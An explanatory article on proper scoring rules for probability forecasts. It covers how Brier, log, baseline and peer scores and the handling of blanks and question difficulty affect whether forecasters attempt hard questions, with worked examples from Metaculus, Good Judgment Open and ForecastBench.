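# Rewarding forecasters for attempting hard questions without rewarding reckless guessing

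## What does a proper scoring rule reward?

A scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts. It uses the probability a forecaster gave an event and whether the event happened to calculate a score. Meteorologists devised the first such rules to check rain forecasts, and economists later adopted them to get people to reveal what they believe. Public forecasting platforms now use them to grade volunteers. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). AI developers apply the same formulas to models that state a confidence in their answers.

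A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. This guarantee covers only people who have already decided to answer. Someone who runs a tournament or pays for research usually also wants people to take on hard questions, where an honest answer may be "perhaps 20 percent", without attracting people who bluff. A common complaint is that proper scores discourage such honest answers. Whether they do depends on what the scores measure.

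### The Brier score and the log score

Every forecasting question needs a resolution, the settled answer against which the organiser grades the forecasts. Take a question that resolves yes or no, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Let y be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and let r be the probability of yes that the forecaster reports. Then

Brier score = (r − y)².

Lower scores are better. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions.

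Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score because existing grading systems were distorting forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather. He called this "hedging" or "playing the system". His original formula adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the figures used here.

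The log score goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. It is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

Log score = ln(r) if yes, ln(1 − r) if no.

A higher log score is better, and the maximum is 0, for certainty in the right answer. Many authors flip the sign. The log and Brier scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares a forecaster who says 99% with one who says 99.9%. Under the log score, the 99.9% forecast gains 0.009 more if it is right and loses 2.3 more if it is wrong. Under the Brier score, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the penalty for being wrong only from 0.980 to 0.998. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens has a log score of minus infinity, though Metaculus avoids this by limiting yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

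### Why the honest report is the best one

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of yes is p and reports r. The expected Brier score, by the forecaster's own lights, is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only r, which appears only in the squared term. That term is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so only the honest report gives the best expected score, and the Brier score is strictly proper. The expected log score is p ln(r) + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). It rises as r increases to p and falls after that, so it is also highest at r = p.

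Probably the most natural scoring rule is not proper. It gives forecasters the probability they assigned to whatever happened, so someone who said 80% gets 0.8 for a yes and 0.2 for a no. Metaculus tests this rule on whether the next roll of a fair die will be a six. An honest forecaster says 17% and expects 0.72, but one who says 5% expects 0.80, and one who says 0% expects 0.83. Under the log score, the honest forecast does best, averaging −0.45, against −0.54 for 5% and −0.51 for 30%.

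In general, the expected payment under this rule, pr + (1 − p)(1 − r), is a straight line in r, so it is highest at one end. Anyone who thinks yes is even slightly more likely than no therefore does best by claiming to be certain. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example with three kinds of weather. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain expects 0.54 from reporting those beliefs and 0.70 from reporting a 100% chance of sun. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) rejects this linear score "despite its intuitive appeal". It is a very poor choice for discouraging reckless guessing, because it rewards people for overstating their confidence.

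The proof for the Brier score assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected score, an assumption that matters once money is involved. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, consider an analyst who earns 100 × (1 − Brier score) and believes a project has a 75% chance of success. The honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A report of 50% pays 75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50% to get the certain 75, even though the rule is proper in the usual sense. Luck mostly averages out over hundreds of small questions, but not when one large payment depends on a single question.

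### Calibration and the ability to tell events apart

Forecasters are calibrated if events to which they give 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. Good forecasters also give consistently different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't, which Merkle and Hartman (2018) call discrimination in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*.

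Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, distinguish calibration from the ability to sort rainy days from dry ones, using an example where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, since it rains on half of the 50% days, but only the first helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A third forecaster, who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days, sorts the days perfectly but is miscalibrated, because it rains on all of the 75% days and none of the 25% days.

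| Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration error | Variation within groups | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The middle columns are computed by grouping the days that had the same forecast. The calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's forecast and how often it actually rained in that group. The variation within groups, which Foster and Hart call refinement, measures how mixed the outcomes in each group are. The two always add up to the Brier score. The badly labelled forecaster scores much better than the calibrated but uninformative one, which seems right, because a user who notices the pattern can relabel the forecasts. Brier found a milder case of bad labelling in a series of 85 real rain forecasts. Rain was more frequent when the stated probability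 was higher, but it rained on only about half of the occasions given a probability of 80% or more.

Forecasters can also be well calibrated without any expertise. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee long-run calibration, whatever the weather does, by following a randomised procedure that uses no meteorology. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration alone cannot distinguish expertise from an uninformative procedure. A sponsor who rewards only calibration will therefore reward forecasters for answering "50%" to every question in a set where about half the answers are yes. Proper scores reward refinement as well as calibration, and *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that every proper scoring rule can be split into these two parts. Proper rules can still disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better. Waghmare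 and Ziegel point out that no amount of data removes this disagreement, so choosing between the Brier and log scores partly means deciding which mistakes matter.

### How much of the score belongs to the question

Set r = p in the formula for the expected Brier score and the squared term disappears. What remains is the score that an honest forecaster expects:

p(1 − p).

An honest forecaster who gives an event probability p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), where lower is better. This is 0.09 at 10% or 90%, 0.21 at 30%, and 0.25 at 50%, its maximum. The expected log score, where higher is better, is also worst at 50%, at about −0.69, compared with about −0.33 at 10%. Honest forecasters who are unsure therefore expect worse scores than those who are nearly sure, even though neither could expect a better score by reporting a different probability.

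An event's uncertainty can affect a forecaster's Brier score more than a modest error in the forecast does. Hoessly (2025) calculates both effects in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. Misstating a probability by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the true probability. Moving from an event with a true chance of 10% to one with a true chance of 20% adds 0.07, even if the forecaster gets both probabilities exactly right. Hoessly also simulated medical predictions, taking patients' true risks from models fitted to a US health survey. Predictions of smoking that matched every patient's risk exactly had a median Brier score of 0.168, while predictions of osteoporosis that overstated the risks by ten points scored 0.064. The flawed predictions scored far better because only 7% of people in the survey had osteoporosis, while 26% smoked.

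Raw averages are a poor way to compare forecasters who answered different questions. Gneiting and Raftery hold that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Someone who spends a year forecasting toss-up elections will probably have a worse average than someone who spends it predicting that the sun will rise, but the difference is almost no evidence of who is more skilled.

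But p depends on what the forecaster knows as well as on the question. In the place with alternating rain, a newcomer who has not spotted the pattern honestly says 50% and expects a score of 0.25, while a resident who has spotted it expects 0. Or suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and knows that an afternoon of reading will move the estimate to either 80% or 20%. The reading improves the expected score from 0.25 to 0.16, a gain of 0.09. A proper score rewards work through this improvement, which economists call the value of information.

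### What to report, whether to answer, how much work to do

A forecaster facing a question has to choose how much to research it, whether to answer, and what probability to report. Properness determines only the last choice.

Whether a forecaster should answer depends on the payoff for skipping, which a scheme can set freely. Neyman notes that a proper rule stays proper after adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number. Suppose a tournament gives zero points for a skipped question. If it pays minus the Brier score for an answer, an honest forecaster at 50% expects −0.25 and should skip. If it pays one minus the Brier score, the same forecaster expects 0.75 and should answer. The best report is 50% in both tournaments. Metaculus gives zero for skipped questions and rescales the log score against a uniform guess or the other forecasters, so answers can earn positive points.

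How much work is worth doing depends on the stakes. If the tournament pays 100 dollars per Brier point, the afternoon of reading is worth nine dollars to the forecaster, which most people would not consider enough. At 1,000 dollars per point, it is worth ninety. Both payment schemes are proper. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) points out that any proper rule rewards forecasters for truthfully reporting the predictions they have formed, but not every proper rule makes it worthwhile to first gather information that takes effort to get. Liu and Saona add that proper rules can differ greatly in how much they reward being informed, which gives a sponsor some room in deciding how to pay for effort.

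A good scheme should encourage honest low-confidence attempts and deter reckless guesses. An honest low-confidence attempt is an answer given with low confidence, sincerely stated. For example, a forecaster might read everything available about a bill in parliament, think it has a 30% chance of passing by June, and say 30%. A guess is reckless if the forecaster states more confidence than they have grounds for, or if the expected harm of an error exceeds the expected benefit of answering. If the same forecaster says 95% to look decisive, the guess is reckless in the first sense. The Brier score deals with this well, because the forecaster's expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.63.

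The score (r − y)² does not penalize recklessness about harm, because it depends only on the stated probability r and the outcome y. A pharmacist who is 60% sure of a dose, says so, and hands over the pills has reported honestly, but the answer was still reckless if a wrong dose could kill the patient. Whoever designs the scheme has to account separately in the payoffs for the harm of acting on a wrong answer.

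## Does a proper score punish an honest attempt at a hard question?

Suppose a forecaster can choose which of twenty yes/no questions to answer. They are 95% sure of the answer to ten of them and 60% sure of the answer to the other ten, and they are well calibrated in both cases. Should they attempt the ten hard ones?

Whether a proper score punishes an honest attempt at a hard question depends on what forecasters receive for not answering and on whether the organiser adds up scores or averages them.

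An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 on each easy question and 0.24 on each hard one. If the organiser adds these scores up as penalties and gives no penalty for a blank, the forecaster expects a penalty of 0.475 for answering only the easy questions and 2.875 for answering all twenty. The complaint is right about this scheme, but the scheme also penalises answers to easy questions, because a blank gets the same score as a perfect forecast.

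### Measuring an attempt against a reference forecast

The problem goes away if a blank earns whatever some reference forecast, such as 50%, would have earned. Let p be the forecaster's belief and r the reference forecast, fixed in advance. Skipping then gives an expected Brier score of (r − p)² + p(1 − p), while an honest answer gives p(1 − p). The expected gain from answering is the difference:

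(r − p)².

This is never negative, and it is zero only when the forecaster agrees with the reference. The term p(1 − p), which makes scores on hard questions look bad, cancels because a blank now receives the same penalty.

The argument works for every proper score. Waghmare and Ziegel write S(P, Q) for the expected penalty from reporting P when the outcome follows Q. Under a proper rule, S(Q, Q) is never larger than S(P, Q), and they call the difference, S(P, Q) − S(Q, Q), the divergence. If P is the reference and Q is the forecaster's belief, the divergence is what the forecaster expects to gain by answering. For the log score, it equals p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)), where p is the forecaster's probability and r is the reference probability.

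This is the gain the forecaster expects based on their own probability. If they are calibrated, it is also their average gain in practice, as long as the reference is the same on all the questions to which they give the same probability. So an honest, calibrated attempt never loses in expectation against a fixed reference, but it may gain little. Against a reference of 50%, the forecaster's average gain is 0.2025 on an easy question and only 0.01 on a hard one.

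The organiser has to subtract the reference's score rather than divide by it. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, lists the skill score, the percentage improvement on a reference's Brier score, among rules that are common but not proper. Suppose the reference forecast is 20%, the forecaster believes 60%, and the organiser calculates the percentage separately for each question. If the answer is no, the reference scores 0.04, and dividing by that magnifies the forecaster's error so much that reporting about 9% gives the best expected score.

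### The baseline score

Metaculus uses a score with a built-in reference of 50%. For a yes/no question,

Baseline score = 100 × (log₂(probability given to what happened) + 1).

On a yes-or-no question, a blank or a forecast of 50% earns 0 whatever happens, and certainty in the right answer earns 100. For a question with N possible answers, the reference forecast gives each a probability of 1/N, and the score is 100 × (1 + ln(probability given to what happened)/ln N).

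A low-confidence forecast can therefore earn points. On a question with eight possible answers, a forecaster might honestly give 30% to one and 10% to each of the others. They score about +42 if their favourite is right and −11 if it is wrong. Their favourite will probably be wrong, but their expected score is about +5, which is better than leaving the question blank.

In the twenty-question example, the forecaster expects about 71 points on each easy question and about 3 on each hard one. Claiming 95% on a hard question would lower the expected score on it to about −77.

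| | Easy ten only | All twenty, honestly | All twenty, claiming 95% throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0475 | 0.144 | 0.205 |
| Total baseline score | 714 | 743 | −60 |
| Average baseline score | 71 | 37 | −3 |

As a sponsor would want, the total score rises slightly when the forecaster attempts the hard questions honestly, and ten reckless guesses erase all the points earned on the easy ones.

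### Sums and averages

Answering the hard questions also roughly halves the average baseline score, from 71 to 37, so forecasters should answer them if they want a high total rather than a high average. Averaging only the answered questions has the same effect as giving forecasters their current average on every question they skip. An attempt is therefore worthwhile only if it scores above that average, which is harder for forecasters with better records.

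Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove this for the Brier score. A forecaster whose average score is p(1 − p) should skip every question with a probability between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly. After the ten easy questions, the forecaster in the example should skip everything between 5% and 95%.

Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of b² will worsen it with any forecast between b and 1 − b, whichever way the question resolves. If the average is 0.0475, b is about 0.22. A 60% forecast then scores 0.16 even if the event happens, over three times the forecaster's average.

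This can discourage people even when there is no prize. *A complaint about using average Brier scores* reports that its writer became reluctant to forecast highly uncertain things soon after adding Fatebook, a forecasting app, to a Slack workspace. That is only one person's experience, but the arithmetic would lead us to expect it.

Question writers can also improve a platform's average score by choosing easier questions. Metaculus was asking whether SpaceX would land people on Mars before 2030, and *Can you cheat the Brier score?* describes a hypothetical rival platform that gets a better average by asking about 2020 instead.

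Averaging the differences between a forecaster's scores and the crowd's does not solve the problem. Suppose the crowd gives an event 5% and one forecaster knows for certain that it will not happen. The forecaster can beat the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025, or 0.005 on Brier's original doubled scale. According to Sempere and Lawsen, good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so one who wants to protect that average should keep this knowledge to themselves. If the organiser adds up the differences instead, even a tiny improvement raises the forecaster's total.

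Averages are harmless when everyone must answer the same questions, because the total is then the average times a constant. Hard questions can even count for more than easy ones, because uncertain questions leave more room for improvement. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about rare events that have a 5% chance. Someone who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips averages about 0.125. Someone who has no insight into the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips gets a better average, about 0.1.

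### Questions that stay open for weeks

Forecasters on public platforms can usually choose when to start forecasting a question and update their forecasts until it closes. Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over the whole time a question is open and counts the time before their first forecast as zero. In its example, a question is open for five days and resolves yes. The forecaster makes no forecast on day one, then gives 40% on day two, 70% on days three and four, and 80% on day five. The daily baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27. Forecasters who expect to score above zero therefore have a reason to start early.

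When a question resolves before its planned closing date, Metaculus scores the remaining days as zero, which keeps forecasters honest. In an example from Metaculus, Alex has a 20% chance of failing a performance review this week and being fired immediately. If they pass, they have a 5% chance of losing their job at the end of the year. The honest forecast that Alex will be fired this year is therefore 24% this week and 5% afterwards if they pass.

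Without the added zeros, the first week would make up the whole score if Alex failed the review. Saying 99% this week and 5% afterwards would then earn an expected 68 points, while honest forecasts would earn 36. With the zeros, honest forecasts earn an expected 56 points and the bluff earns 48.

### The peer score

A fixed reference of 50% is easy to beat on many questions. Metaculus' peer score uses the other forecasters as the reference:

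Peer score = 100 × (the forecaster's log score − the average log score of the others).

Peer scores on a question always add up to zero across its forecasters, so the forecasters cannot all gain by answering. A forecaster who skips the question gets zero, which is also the average score of those who answer. Metaculus uses the weighted sum of these scores to rank forecasters and determine their prizes in its current tournaments.

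A crowd's average forecast scores better than its members do on average, so a forecaster can gain by copying it. Suppose two people give an event 40% and 80%, and a third copies their average of 60%. If the event happens, the copier has a Brier score of 0.16 and the others average 0.20. If it doesn't, the copier has 0.36 and the others average 0.40. The copier's score is better by 0.04 either way. Sempere and Lawsen prove more generally that when Brier scores are measured relative to other forecasters' average score, a forecaster who knows nothing should copy the crowd's average rather than leave a blank.

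Adding up scores encourages honest attempts at hard questions, but its main drawback is that it also rewards people for answering everything without thought. Lawsen and Sempere wrote about this when Metaculus still used an older points system. One of them, a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought that someone could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community's median. Metaculus now hides the community's forecast at the start of many tournament questions. Lawsen and Sempere also see a benefit in near-copying, because newcomers who slightly adjust the crowd's forecast get a lot of practice and may make that forecast better.

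### What organisers do with blanks

The table shows the forecaster's average Brier score over all twenty questions if they answer the easy ten and leave the hard ten blank. Answering all twenty honestly would give 0.144, so skipping the hard ten improves the score wherever the table shows a lower number.

| What the organiser does with a blank | Average if the hard ten are blank | Better to answer? |
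|---|---|---|
| Gives it a Brier score of zero | 0.024 | No |
| Leaves it out of the average | 0.0475 | No |
| Fills in 50% | 0.149 | Yes |
| Fills in the forecast of a crowd that says 80% on all ten | 0.164 | Yes |
| Fills in the forecast of a crowd that correctly says 90% on five and 30% on five | 0.099 | No |

A score of zero means a perfect forecast under a plain Brier score, a 50% forecast under the baseline score, and average performance among competitors under the peer score. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a relative Brier score, which is the forecaster's Brier score minus the crowd's median score, multiplied by the share of days on which the forecaster had an active forecast. The site ranks competitors by the sum of these scores and gives zero for skipped questions, "so you aren't penalized for skipping". But the large number near the top of each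 profile is the forecaster's average Brier score, which gets worse when they attempt toss-ups, so the site gives forecasters conflicting incentives.

Filling in a forecast is more common when the organiser wants an answer to every question. In *ForecastBench*, a regularly updated test of AI forecasters, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) require models to answer all 1,000 questions in a set. They fill gaps with 50% on questions drawn from statistical datasets, and with the crowd's forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. They admit that using the crowd's forecast may seem too generous, but they did not want models to gain an advantage simply by copying it from a website. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench data from August 2026, describes stricter rules: models need 95% coverage to appear on the leaderboard, and every missing forecast counts as 50%.

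Two contests based on the yearly predictions of Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used different rules for skipped questions. Sam Marks, who ran the 2022 contest, published Alexander's probability for each of its 74 events and treated a blank as agreement with it. Forecasters could see that probability before deciding whether to answer, so a calibrated forecaster who took it into account could expect to score at least as well by answering as by skipping. The following year's rules, in Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022), gave skipped questions an average score. Entrants had to answer at least a quarter of the 50 questions, and Alexander offered an extra prize for those who answered many.

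A minimum number of answers is mainly meant to stop lucky people from winning. When Metaculus first ranked users by average peer score, the top places went to people who had answered fewer than five questions. It then required 30 answers, and all the winners had between 30 and 40. Changing the minimum only changed which people just above it won. Metaculus finally decided to treat anyone with fewer than 40 answers as having scored zero on the missing ones.

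The current version, described in Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, divides the sum of a forecaster's peer scores by their total coverage, which is the number of questions they forecast, with each weighted by the fraction of its lifetime during which they had a forecast standing. Metaculus treats coverage below 30 as 30, so the average behaves like a sum for people who have answered few questions. In the example, applying this rule to the baseline scores gives 714/30 = 23.8 for the easy ten and 743/30 = 24.8 for all twenty, so the hard questions are worth attempting. Once coverage passes 30, an attempt raises the forecaster's score only if it beats their average.

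Dividing by coverage also stopped a late start from lowering a good forecaster's average by itself. Under the earlier rule, someone who averaged +20 over 40 questions, joined a new one halfway through, and did just as well from then on would get +10 for it, lowering their average to +19.8. Under the new rule, their average stays at +20.

### When honest attempts lose

Honest beginners can still misjudge how much they know. Suppose a beginner honestly says 75% on the ten hard questions but is right only 60% of the time. Their expected Brier score is 0.2625, worse than the 0.25 they would get for a filled-in 50%, and their expected baseline score is about −5. Under the Brier score, a forecast has a better expected score than 50% only if it is closer to the true frequency than 50% is. On a hard question with a frequency of 60%, a beginner who is more than ten points too confident would do better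 on average by leaving it blank. On an easy question with a frequency of 95%, even a forecast of 100% has a better expected score than a blank.

How common this is depends on training and feedback. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that weather forecasters appear particularly well calibrated. Members of the Good Judgment Project, a research team that trained volunteers and competed in a US government forecasting tournament, were also well calibrated. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* (Davies and Ferris, 2022) describes two small contests on COVID-19 for trainee public health specialists in England, with 17 entrants in the first and nine in the second. Most, but not all, entrants beat the benchmark of zero on a skill score. The average baseline score across all resolved Metaculus questions was +13 as of November 2023, which suggests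 that typical attempts there score better than leaving the question blank. But Metaculus forecasters choose their questions and can often see the community's forecast, so this average is weak evidence about beginners working alone.

Risk-averse people may skip a question they expect to gain from. A forecaster who honestly reports 60% gains 26 baseline points if right and loses 32 if wrong, for an expected gain of 3. Someone who strongly dislikes losing points will prefer the certain zero from skipping. Exams that deduct marks for wrong answers provide some evidence of this. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* cites research finding that cautious students with partial knowledge leave questions blank when others of equal ability would guess. Its own study found fewer blanks under elimination testing, which gives students credit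 for ruling out wrong options.

*Evidence of gender bias in True-False-Abstain medical examinations* looked at 15 exams. Women abstained 3% more often than men and gave 3% fewer correct answers, with no significant difference in wrong answers. This suggests that caution lowered their marks, although the researchers picked these exams because they had large gaps between men's and women's results. A forecaster who can state low confidence, such as 60%, risks less than a candidate who must commit to true or false, so the effect may well be weaker under a proper score.

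The reward for answering may also be too small to justify the effort. If a contest pays 100 dollars per Brier point and scores blanks as 50% forecasts, an honest answer to one of the hard questions earns an expected one dollar, which doesn't cover an hour of research. Questions that stay open take more work because forecasters have to keep up with the news. Metaculus acknowledges that people with good judgment can score poorly because they had no time to update their forecasts. It has considered a leaderboard that counts only each forecaster's last forecast before the community's view is revealed.

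In the last row of the table, the forecaster says 60% on all ten hard questions and is perfectly calibrated, but the competitors know more. They have found a clue that splits the questions into five with a 90% chance of yes and five with a 30% chance. Their expected Brier score is 0.15 against the forecaster's 0.24, and the forecaster's expected peer score is about −21. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) gives the general result that, if everyone has the same prior beliefs, whoever has more information expects a better score under any strictly proper rule.

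This is consistent with the earlier proof, which assumed a fixed reference. Here the reference changes from question to question and reflects information the forecaster lacks. If forecasters could see the crowd's forecasts, they could learn from them, and an honest attempt would again have an expected score at least as good as that of a blank, which earns the crowd's score. When the forecasts are hidden, a forecaster who suspects that the others are better informed has good reason to leave the question blank.

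Metaculus had a version of this problem with its old relative score, which compared each forecaster with the community's median. That median was very hard to beat, so most people had negative scores. Metaculus reports that this demoralised many forecasters and discouraged them from entering tournaments. The newer peer score compares each forecaster with the average competitor, whom many can beat.

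## Which questions do forecasters choose, and can scores allow for difficulty?

To compare forecasters who answered different questions, an organiser has to estimate how hard each question was. Knowing how people pick their questions also helps, because their choices may be a sign of ability.

### Do good forecasters pick easy questions?

In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) studied the choices people made in geopolitical forecasting. They found that good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones, even though attempting a toss-up worsens a good forecaster's average score.

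The researchers started from a psychometric model, similar to those examiners use to score school tests, that estimates people's underlying ability from their forecasts. Their extended version also uses which questions each person answered. They concluded that this information helps in estimating ability, even when the model already includes the forecasts themselves.

The finding is a correlation with several possible explanations. People who know a lot may find more questions they can answer. People who enjoy a tournament may answer more and work harder, and those who start badly may lose interest. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, list question choice among the behavioural signs of skill, along with how often people log in and update their forecasts. They think such signs are more useful to organisers looking for talent than to forecasters trying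 to improve.

Merkle and colleagues suggest that their model could encourage participation, presumably because answering more questions would raise a person's estimated ability. But a forecaster who knew this could raise their estimate by copying the crowd on every question. Sempere, in *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, makes the same objection to any reward for activity, arguing that rewarding a sign of skill is likely to break its connection with skill.

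If stronger forecasters answer more questions, the people who leave a question blank are not a random sample of forecasters, which complicates scoring. On a question that only experts attempt, the average answer is hard to beat, and an expert who matches it will look ordinary.

### Does scoring against the crowd solve the problem?

Subtracting the crowd's Brier score from each forecaster's removes the appeal of easy questions, because the crowd does well on them too. But Sempere and Lawsen showed that forecasters protecting a good average lead over the crowd still have a reason to be selective, and will look for questions where they think the crowd is badly wrong.

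A forecaster expects to beat the crowd's Brier score by the squared gap between their own probability and the crowd's. Suppose a forecaster has time for only one of two questions. The crowd gives a 50% chance that a central bank will cut rates, and the forecaster would say 55%. The crowd gives a minor film a 30% chance of winning a prize, and the forecaster would say 60%. The expected gain is 0.0025 on the rate cut and 0.09 on the film, which is 36 times as much.

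Whether this incentive is bad depends on what the organiser wants. It helps if the aim is to improve the crowd's forecasts across the board, because people will spend their time where the crowd needs the most correction. Sempere accepts that the incentive is not necessarily a problem. It is a problem if a sponsor needs careful work on the rate cut in particular. It also makes forecasters harder to compare, because one who looks for questions the crowd has misjudged will have a larger average lead over the crowd than an equally skilled one who doesn't select questions that way.

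A tournament that struggles to attract forecasters will probably gain more from extra participants than from a perfect rule about which questions they pick. Scoring forecasters relative to the crowd is simple and removes the crudest incentive, which is to pick questions whose answers are nearly certain.

Sempere proposes two stronger remedies. One is to make everyone answer every question, and the other is to fill in the community's median wherever a forecaster leaves a blank. Over a fixed set of questions, filling in the median gives the same ranking as adding up how much better or worse each forecaster scored than the median. The main difference, as Sempere partly acknowledges, is psychological, because people who skip a question see their own average get worse when the median turns out to be badly wrong.

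### Three forecasters and two questions

Statisticians have more elaborate ways to allow for difficulty. In the simplest example, Ana answers only a hard question, Cy answers only an easy one, and Bo answers both. The first two columns of the table give their Brier scores, so lower is better throughout.

| | Easy question | Hard question | Raw average | Average after subtracting each question's mean | Fixed-effects score |
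|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | blank | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Bo | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Cy | 0.10 | blank | 0.10 | +0.02 | 0.18 |

Cy has the best raw average and Ana the worst. But Ana beat Bo on the question they both answered, and Bo beat Cy on the one they both answered, so the correct ranking is probably the reverse.

Subtracting the mean score on each question correctly ranks Ana ahead of Cy. The mean is 0.20 on the hard question and 0.08 on the easy one, so Ana is 0.02 better than average on the hard question and Cy is 0.02 worse than average on the easy one. However, the correction depends on who else answers each question. If two novices also answer the easy question and score 0.18 each, its mean rises to 0.13. Cy's adjusted score becomes −0.03, which is better than Ana's −0.02, even though Cy's forecasts haven't changed.

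A two-way fixed-effects model avoids this by estimating everyone's ability and every question's difficulty together. It assumes that

score = overall average + a term for the forecaster + a term for the question + luck,

and finds the terms that fit the observed scores best. In the example, Bo did 0.16 worse on the hard question than on the easy one, so the model takes the hard question to be 0.16 harder for everybody. That lets it fill in the blanks. Ana would have scored 0.02 on the easy question, for an average of 0.10, and Cy would have scored 0.26 on the hard one, for an average of 0.18. The two novices no longer matter. Each gets a term of their own, which absorbs their bad scores without changing the estimated difficulty of the question.

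The comparison between Ana and Cy depends entirely on Bo. If Bo had special knowledge of the easy question, the model would overestimate the difference in difficulty and give Ana too much credit. With only Bo linking the questions, nobody could tell whether this had happened. A real tournament needs many people linking the questions, so that their quirks average out.

### Standardised scores and item response models

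Researchers who study tournaments often standardise scores. For each question, they subtract the average score from a forecaster's score and divide the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of whether good forecasters write differently from bad ones, did this because users of Good Judgment Open choose their own questions. The study acknowledges that there are many ways to make such an adjustment and that it is difficult to justify one over another.

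Dividing by the spread of the crowd's scores makes a small lead on a near-certain question count for more, so a forecaster who knows that a 5% event will not happen gets more credit. But it would be a poor way to pay people, because it can reward them for misreporting their beliefs. Imagine a large crowd split evenly between forecasts of 5%, 10% and 15%. The standard deviation of their Brier scores is about 0.008 if the event does not happen and about 0.073 if it does. The same difference in Brier score therefore counts about nine times as much when the event does not happen, and someone who believes 10% would get the best expected score by reporting about 1%. Researchers can safely use standardised scores to analyse a finished tournament, as long as the forecasters were not trying to maximise them.

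Difficulty also changes while a question is open, since an election is easier to forecast the day before than six months before. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) therefore standardises scores separately for each question on each day. People who started late got the median score for the days they missed. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) instead compares each forecast with the crowd's median at that moment. This simple subtraction controls for the difficulty of the question and the date.

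Item response models, which testing bodies developed for exams such as the SAT, allow questions to differ in more than difficulty. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the example of a very easy maths problem. It cannot separate a moderately able student from a brilliant one, because both will solve it, but it may separate two weak students quite well. To apply this idea to forecasting, researchers first transform the Brier scores so that they are less bunched together and higher numbers are better. A simple version of the model then assumes that

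transformed score = b + a × (the forecaster's ability) + luck,

where b measures how easy the question is and a measures how strongly its scores depend on ability. For a coin flip, a is zero, and the model learns nothing from someone who called it correctly. If a is the same for every question, this becomes the fixed-effects model again.

The extra flexibility is useful when some questions are mostly luck. But the model has to estimate two numbers for each question, which takes more data, and forecasters will find it hard to work out why their score changed. Subtraction is easier to check by hand, so it suits a contest with money at stake.

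### How ForecastBench adjusts its scores

ForecastBench, a regularly updated test of AI forecasters, has to compare systems that answered different questions years apart. It originally ranked them by raw Brier scores, which worked while all the forecasters answered the same questions. As models came and went, their questions overlapped less and less, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, switched to a difficulty-adjusted score in 2025 (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

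Each round now has 500 questions. Half of them are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from statistical series, such as whether an inflation measure will have risen by a certain date. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, gives the formula:

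adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

For a market question on the main leaderboard, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. For a dataset question, it is the question's term in a two-way fixed-effects model. The average difficulty is the same for everyone and only puts the result back on a familiar scale.

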